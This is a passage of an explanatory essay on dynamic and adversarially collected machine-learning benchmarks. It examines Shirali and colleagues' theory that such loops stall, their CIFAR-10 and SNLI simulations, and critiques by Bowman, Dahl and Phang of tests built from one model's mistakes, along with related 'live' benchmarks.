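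Shirali and colleagues judged this method impractical, partly because it needs a sum over every possible case. Ordinary boosting avoids the sum by reweighting a fixed training sample, but then it is only guaranteed to remove errors on that sample. The objection seems right for a benchmark meant to find cases that nobody has collected yet.

### Simulations without annotators

Shirali and colleagues simulated sequential benchmarks to see how often something like the theoretical bad run occurs. They used two standard datasets, CIFAR-10 (60,000 small colour images in ten classes) and SNLI (a random sample of 50,000 sentence pairs).

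"A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks" reports simulations that began by training a base model on each dataset and keeping only the examples it classified correctly. This guaranteed that a perfect classifier existed, since the base model was one. The remaining examples, equally weighted, served as both D and D₀. In each round, a newly initialised network was trained on the current mixture. The computer then found every example the network got wrong and added those mistakes to the mixture with equal weights. Runs differed only in the networks' random starting values and any randomness in training.

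| | CIFAR-10 | SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 100 | 50 |
| Rounds per run | 25 | 20 |
| Network | Two convolution layers | Two parallel recurrent (BiLSTM) layers |
| Trainable parameters | 40,000 | 120,000 |
| Base model's training accuracy | 73% | 68% |

On both datasets, the majority vote's average error stayed above zero through the final round, although zero error was attainable. The SNLI results fluctuated more from round to round.

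The team also tested whether the worse runs resembled the theoretical bad run, in which the vote gets a case wrong whenever two models both do. For every pair of models in the early rounds, they calculated the share of cases both models got wrong that the vote also got wrong. A run's resemblance score is the average of this share over all pairs. In the theoretical bad run, the score is 1 for the first 2/ε rounds.

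On CIFAR-10, the score at round 4 had a correlation of 0.46 with the vote's error after 25 rounds. On SNLI, the score at round 6 had a correlation of 0.68 with the error after 20 rounds. Both correlations were statistically significant. The vote's own error at the same early rounds was a poor predictor of its later error, with correlations of 0.18 on CIFAR-10 and −0.27 on SNLI, neither significant.

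This evidence suggests that shared mistakes matter. In a simple linear fit, the resemblance score would account for about 21% of the variation in final error on CIFAR-10 and 46% on SNLI. The weak correlations for early error also undercut the paper's conclusion that good runs stay good and bad runs stay bad, which Shirali and colleagues inferred from the similar spread between CIFAR-10 runs in every round. If that were true from the start, the error at round 4 should have predicted the error at round 25 much better than it did.

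A larger difficulty is that the cause of the remaining error is unclear. The networks were very small, and training doesn't reliably find a perfect solution even when one exists. The paper counts such failures as part of the tolerance ε, which is reasonable in theory, but in the experiment either the data-collection loop or the optimiser could produce a plateau. A vote of 25 networks trained on the original data would have helped to separate the two causes, but the paper doesn't include that comparison.

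The simulations are also far from a live benchmark. No people wrote new examples, and the team measured error on the same cases the networks had trained on, so the results don't show how the networks would do on new images or sentences. The team also kept only the examples that the base model got right, which removed label noise by design, so the runs don't test Theorem 3.6 either. The simulations ran for 20 or 25 rounds, which isn't enough to establish the paper's conclusion that the barrier remains "no matter how long we run them".

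### Does the theory explain the plateaus people saw?

"A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks" says in its abstract that its results provide "a causal explanation for observed bottlenecks in empirical work". The 20-round human trial by Wallace and colleagues, the best available test of this claim, gives it little support.

The trial's timing doesn't fit the theory well. The theory guarantees gains only in the first three rounds, but in the trial the updated loop took the lead only after round four. This doesn't contradict the theorems, which assume unlimited data in every round. The trial's data were limited, so later rounds helped partly by adding examples. The trial also scored single models, while the theorems' strongest guarantees are for votes among several models.

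The theorem also doesn't explain the size of the remaining error. The best model in the trial was still wrong on 15.6% of the test, but even if the tolerance ε were that high, the floor of ε²/8 would be only 0.3%. A run could stall above that floor, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it.

Forgetting by single models is a better candidate, but the trial shows little sign of it. The theory allows the twentieth model an error of up to 20ε on the starting data, so a tolerance of 0.8% would permit what the trial found. However, writers fooled the updated model less often as the rounds went on. On a pooled set of held-out examples from every round and all three groups, the updated loop's data again gave the best results in the long run. Pooling could hide losses on particular rounds, but a broad loss of old material should have shown up.

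The comparison group is the strongest evidence against the explanation. Accuracy with ordinary data, which were collected without a model, rose quickly and then flattened at a lower level than the loop reached. A flaw in the loop can't have caused that plateau, but the limits of RoBERTa, or of what people can write about ten paragraphs, could have caused both plateaus.

The question-answering trial by Kaushik and colleagues had only one round, so a stall after three rounds also cannot explain why adversarial questions made models worse on most outside datasets there. The mechanism in the theorems could still affect some real benchmarks. Wallace and colleagues released their data, so researchers could test this by retraining the models from all twenty rounds and measuring how many mistakes they share.

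## What the results mean for claims that dynamic benchmarks never saturate

The claim that a dynamic benchmark never saturates combines two predictions. Annotators will always find new mistakes, so the test stays hard, and models will keep improving as developers train on those mistakes. Shirali and colleagues' stalling result (Theorem 3.5) undermines only the second prediction.

The two predictions often appear together. *Enhancing Classifier Evaluation* (2025), a paper on fairer ways to compare classifiers, says that people can repeat ANLI's cycle endlessly "to create stronger models and harder benchmarks", and that Dynabench aims for a benchmark that "doesn't get outdated over time". *Agent Island* (2026), which introduces a benchmark based on games between models, says only that Dynabench elicits new adversarial examples "to avoid saturation". Dynabench's page at Facebook AI presents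 the second prediction as an open question.

### Mistakes without progress

In the 3,200-case run, every model gets 40 cases wrong, or 1.25% of the total, no matter how many rounds have passed. Annotators who tried cases at random would fool the current model about once in 80 attempts, in round 3 and in round 3,000 alike. They never run out of mistakes, but the majority vote stops improving after three rounds. (The theorem doesn't prove the first prediction either, because the formal model simply assumes that annotators find every mistake.)

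Dynabench's own measure of progress would not reveal this stall. Kiela and colleagues proposed tracking how often people fool the current model, and expected the rate to fall as models got stronger. If annotators tried the 3,200 cases at random, the rate would stay at 1.25% from the first round onward. It also wouldn't show the early drop in error, from 1.25% for the first model to 0.03% for the vote, because annotators attack single models and only the vote improves.

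Perfect model building (ε = 0) has the opposite result. Since no two models then share a mistake, their average risk after 1,000 rounds can't be above 0.1%. Annotators would find fewer and fewer mistakes, and the benchmark would saturate because it had worked. Kiela and colleagues expected a similar decline. They thought expert linguists would fool models more often than crowdworkers did, but that this rate would "go down quickly" if the platform lived up to its promise. The rate can keep falling on a benchmark that never saturates only if mistakes keep getting rarer without running out.

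Shirali and colleagues judged a benchmark by whether it leads people to build better models, which they called the "first-order concern". They left aside whether adversarial examples make a good test, which was the main subject of the critique that inspired them.

### Tests made from one model's mistakes

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, agreed with Dynabench's builders that existing benchmarks were failing, but argued that Dynabench's remedy, collecting examples on which current models fail, is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark. Any model that makes mistakes will fail a test consisting of its own mistakes, so its low score reveals little about its ability.

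In the 3,200-case run, h₀ and h₁ are equally accurate, but on a test made from h₀'s mistakes, h₀ scores 0% and h₁ scores 97.5%.

Bowman and Dahl worried that developers would exploit a test built from the target model's mistakes. A new model can top the leaderboard by making fewer mistakes than the target, or just by making different ones that the test has no items to catch. Developers could even aim for different mistakes by avoiding all the data the target was pretrained on, so that the two models are less likely to share quirks. The test may also leave out skills the target has already mastered, in which case a new model that lacks them would lose no points.

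*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tested how much the choice of target model matters. Its main experiment used an automatic filter called AFLite instead of human writers. AFLite gives a set of weak classifiers the target model's internal representation of each example, removes the test examples that most of the classifiers get right, and repeats the process on the rest. The experiment used 18 language models, both as targets and as the models evaluated, on two NLI datasets and two multiple-choice commonsense datasets.

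Filtering with stronger target models produced harder tests. On the full test set of MNLI, one of the NLI datasets, most models scored between 80% and 90%. After filtering with the strongest target, a version of Microsoft's DeBERTa, no model scored above 45%, and guessing would score about 33%. The models' ranking also changed with the target. Because every score was between about 35% and 45%, a few examples could move a model several places, so some of the changes in ranking were probably due to chance.

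When the target and the tested model started from the same pretrained model, the tested model usually fell several places in the ranking and never rose. Chance doesn't explain this pattern. The filter also kept more examples on which human annotators had disagreed. This fits Theorem 3.6's prediction that searching for mistakes concentrates label noise, although people also disagree about examples that are difficult or ambiguous.

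There is much less evidence on tests written by people than on tests made by filtering an old dataset. Phang and colleagues trained models on the ordinary NLI datasets and scored them on ANLI. On rounds 2 and 3, most did no better than guessing, and only the largest DeBERTa models did clearly better. RoBERTa, the model writers were trying to fool in both rounds, scored well below chance. The examples were therefore hard for most models and unfairly hard for RoBERTa. The team drew no strong conclusions because writers had targeted only two of the models in the study. A 2022 workshop version of the paper advised researchers to "tread carefully" with adversarial tests.

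In a 2022 talk, *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks*, Bowman went further and called the method "unfixably broken" as a way to make benchmark test sets. If annotators targeted a person instead of a model, and that person made any errors or debatable judgments, the resulting test would give them a score of 0%. This could happen even to a competent person, so the method can't measure anyone's absolute ability.

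Bowman also worried that researchers would cite such scores as evidence that AI systems don't work. Companies that saw the systems working might then stop listening to researchers' other warnings. Kiela and colleagues came close to making that argument when they cited GPT-3's near-random score on ANLI as evidence that models were far from human performance. ANLI's test items are confirmed mistakes of other models and don't represent the task as a whole, although GPT-3's score wasn't low by construction because the items weren't collected against it.

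In the talk, Bowman thought adversarial data collection was more promising for other purposes, such as producing training data, studying how models behave, and comparing the robustness of a known set of models. Bowman and Dahl had also suggested competitions that measure how hard it is to find valid mistakes in each of several systems. Dynabench's error rates are closer to this measure than ANLI's test scores are, because Dynabench counts failed attempts as well as successful ones. But to compare models fairly, the same writers would have to attack all of them under the same conditions.

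### Scoring models on every round

Kiela and colleagues had recommended scoring models on all past rounds and on good static tests. They also argued that a changing benchmark needn't prevent comparison. The annual WMT machine-translation competition, for example, changes its test data, and researchers accept that scores from different years aren't comparable. On fairness between models, Kiela and colleagues noted that ANLI's results didn't differ dramatically across models.

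The 3,200-case run can show how much this advice helps. In the table, the newcomer is a hypothetical outside model that gets 40 cases wrong, all of which every model in the run gets right. The last column weights the run's 40 error sets equally.

| Classifier | True accuracy on D | Score on h₀'s mistakes | Score on all 40 error sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₀ | 98.75% | 0% | 95.1% |
| h₁ | 98.75% | 97.5% | 95.1% |
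| Newcomer | 98.75% | 100% | 100% |
| Majority vote | 99.97% | 97.5% | 97.5% |

Using every round gives h₀ and h₁ the same score, as it should. But the newcomer still ranks first, ahead of a vote that makes one fortieth as many mistakes. If annotators then attacked the newcomer and added its mistakes as a forty-first set, its score would drop only to 97.6%, the same as the vote's new score.

A static test that represents D would rank models correctly, and their scores would be close to their true accuracies. The static half of the advice is therefore more important than it first appears. It also addresses Bowman's point about absolute ability, because a score on a representative test estimates a model's accuracy on D.

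Representative tests become expensive as models improve, because most examples are easy. Bowman and Dahl estimated that a few thousand examples are enough to detect an improvement from 80% to 81%, but detecting one from 98% to 98.1% takes about 100 times as many. By their optimistic estimate, 500,000 examples with ten annotations each would cost over $1 million. Adversarial data collection saves money by concentrating on the cases models get wrong, but selecting those cases distorts the score. In the 2022 talk, Bowman preferred small, hard tests from careful writers who try to cover the whole task. These tests avoid selection by one model but depend on the writers' judgment.

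### Each published round can saturate

Each round of a dynamic benchmark becomes a fixed test once the organisers publish its questions, so later models can saturate it like any other fixed test. Shirali and colleagues cite work by Rohan Taori and others as evidence that adversarially filtered datasets can saturate even faster than static ones.

In 2021, Kiela and colleagues reported that models with over 90% accuracy on the ordinary NLI datasets couldn't exceed 50% on ANLI's second and third rounds. This shows that those rounds were hard for the models of the time, but not that the benchmark would stay hard, because Nie and colleagues' promise of a "moving post" was about rounds that nobody had yet collected. If later models solved all three rounds, the promise could still hold, but only if someone paid for a fourth round and then a fifth. Dynabench did start a fourth NLI round, with two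 differently designed models as targets. The platform later moved to MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., 2025) is a recent example of how long questions from a single adversarial round can stay difficult for models. It collected expert questions across many subjects and screened them against leading language models before accepting them. It reported a best score of 8% on the full set, but developers were reporting scores several times higher before the end of 2025.

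The rise somewhat overstates the models' progress, because screening pushed the early scores down and some of the later models could use tools. The exam was a single round, so it doesn't really test either prediction about dynamic benchmarks. It does show that screening questions against today's best models gives limited protection against high scores from models released within a year.

### Benchmarks that are dynamic in another sense

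Much recent work uses "dynamic benchmark" for a test that changes so that models can't have seen the answers in training. *Can Large Language Models Derive New Knowledge?* (2026), which introduces such a test for biology, describes dynamic benchmarks as continually adding new or modified questions that are absent from the training data. Its examples include LiveBench, LiveCodeBench, and two benchmarks that ask about future events, ForecastBench and FutureX. According to the paper, these benchmarks automatically collect recent material from the web, turn it into questions, and update every week or month.

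*Static Benchmarks Are Broken*, a 2026 conference paper, argues for generating new questions during evaluation. It notes that scores on well-known fixed tests drop sharply when someone reorders the answer choices, rewords the questions or adds distracting text, as they would if a model had memorised particular questions. The paper concludes that the remaining problems of dynamic evaluation are "tractable", while those of static evaluation are "structural".

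Theorem 3.5 doesn't count against that conclusion, because refreshed and generated tests don't have to use one model's mistakes to train the next. They may even choose questions without regard to what any model gets wrong. The mathematical guarantee in RefusalBench (2025), another generated test, is also about measuring models accurately, not improving them.

Fresh questions keep models from being tested on questions they have already seen, but they don't prevent saturation. If a model can answer 98% of a certain kind of question without having seen them, it will also score about 98% on next month's questions of the same kind. To prevent saturation, the organisers would also have to make the questions harder.

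Head-to-head comparison avoids a fixed ceiling in another way. *Agent Island* counts Chatbot Arena, where people judge models against each other, as a dynamic benchmark, and scores its own games similarly. Chatbot Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each competitor a strength and sets the chance that A beats B at A's strength divided by the sum of the two. A stronger opponent can always enter, so the test can keep separating models as long as judges or game rules can determine which did better. But this kind of ranking shows only which model is better, not how many mistakes the best one still makes.

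### What Hardt's group has written since

The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems presents the stalling result alongside the group's more encouraging research on static benchmarks. The group built ImageNot, a dataset with the same scale and number of classes as ImageNet but otherwise as different as possible, and found that popular image models ranked in the same order on both. It also proved that a benchmark can rank models reliably even with noisy labels. When annotators are unreliable, the best use of a labeling budget is to collect one label per example and label more examples.

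Random label errors can leave the ranking of models intact if organisers choose examples without looking at any model's answers, because the errors tend to lower every model's score similarly. Adversarial data collection favours wrong labels that contradict one particular model, which is why label noise comes to dominate the data in Theorem 3.6.

Hardt (2025), in the book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, lists many of the complaints that motivated Dynabench, including overfitting and data artifacts. In an article with the same title, Hardt accepts these criticisms but argues that fixed tests have still driven so much progress because model rankings often carry over from one dataset to another, even though scores don't. Hardt adds that this stability doesn't extend to benchmarks that combine many tasks into one ranking of language models, where adding weak models can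 change the order of the best ones.

The article also describes a threat to the first prediction, that annotators will always find new mistakes. As models overtake the people who evaluate them, researchers are running out of ways to test them. If annotators can't tell whether an answer is wrong, they can't collect it as a mistake, and other people can't confirm it. AI judges are of limited help because they are biased in their own favour. Statistical methods can correct this bias with some human-checked answers, but when the tested model is at least as good as the judge, even the best such method helps no more than doubling the number of human-checked answers would.
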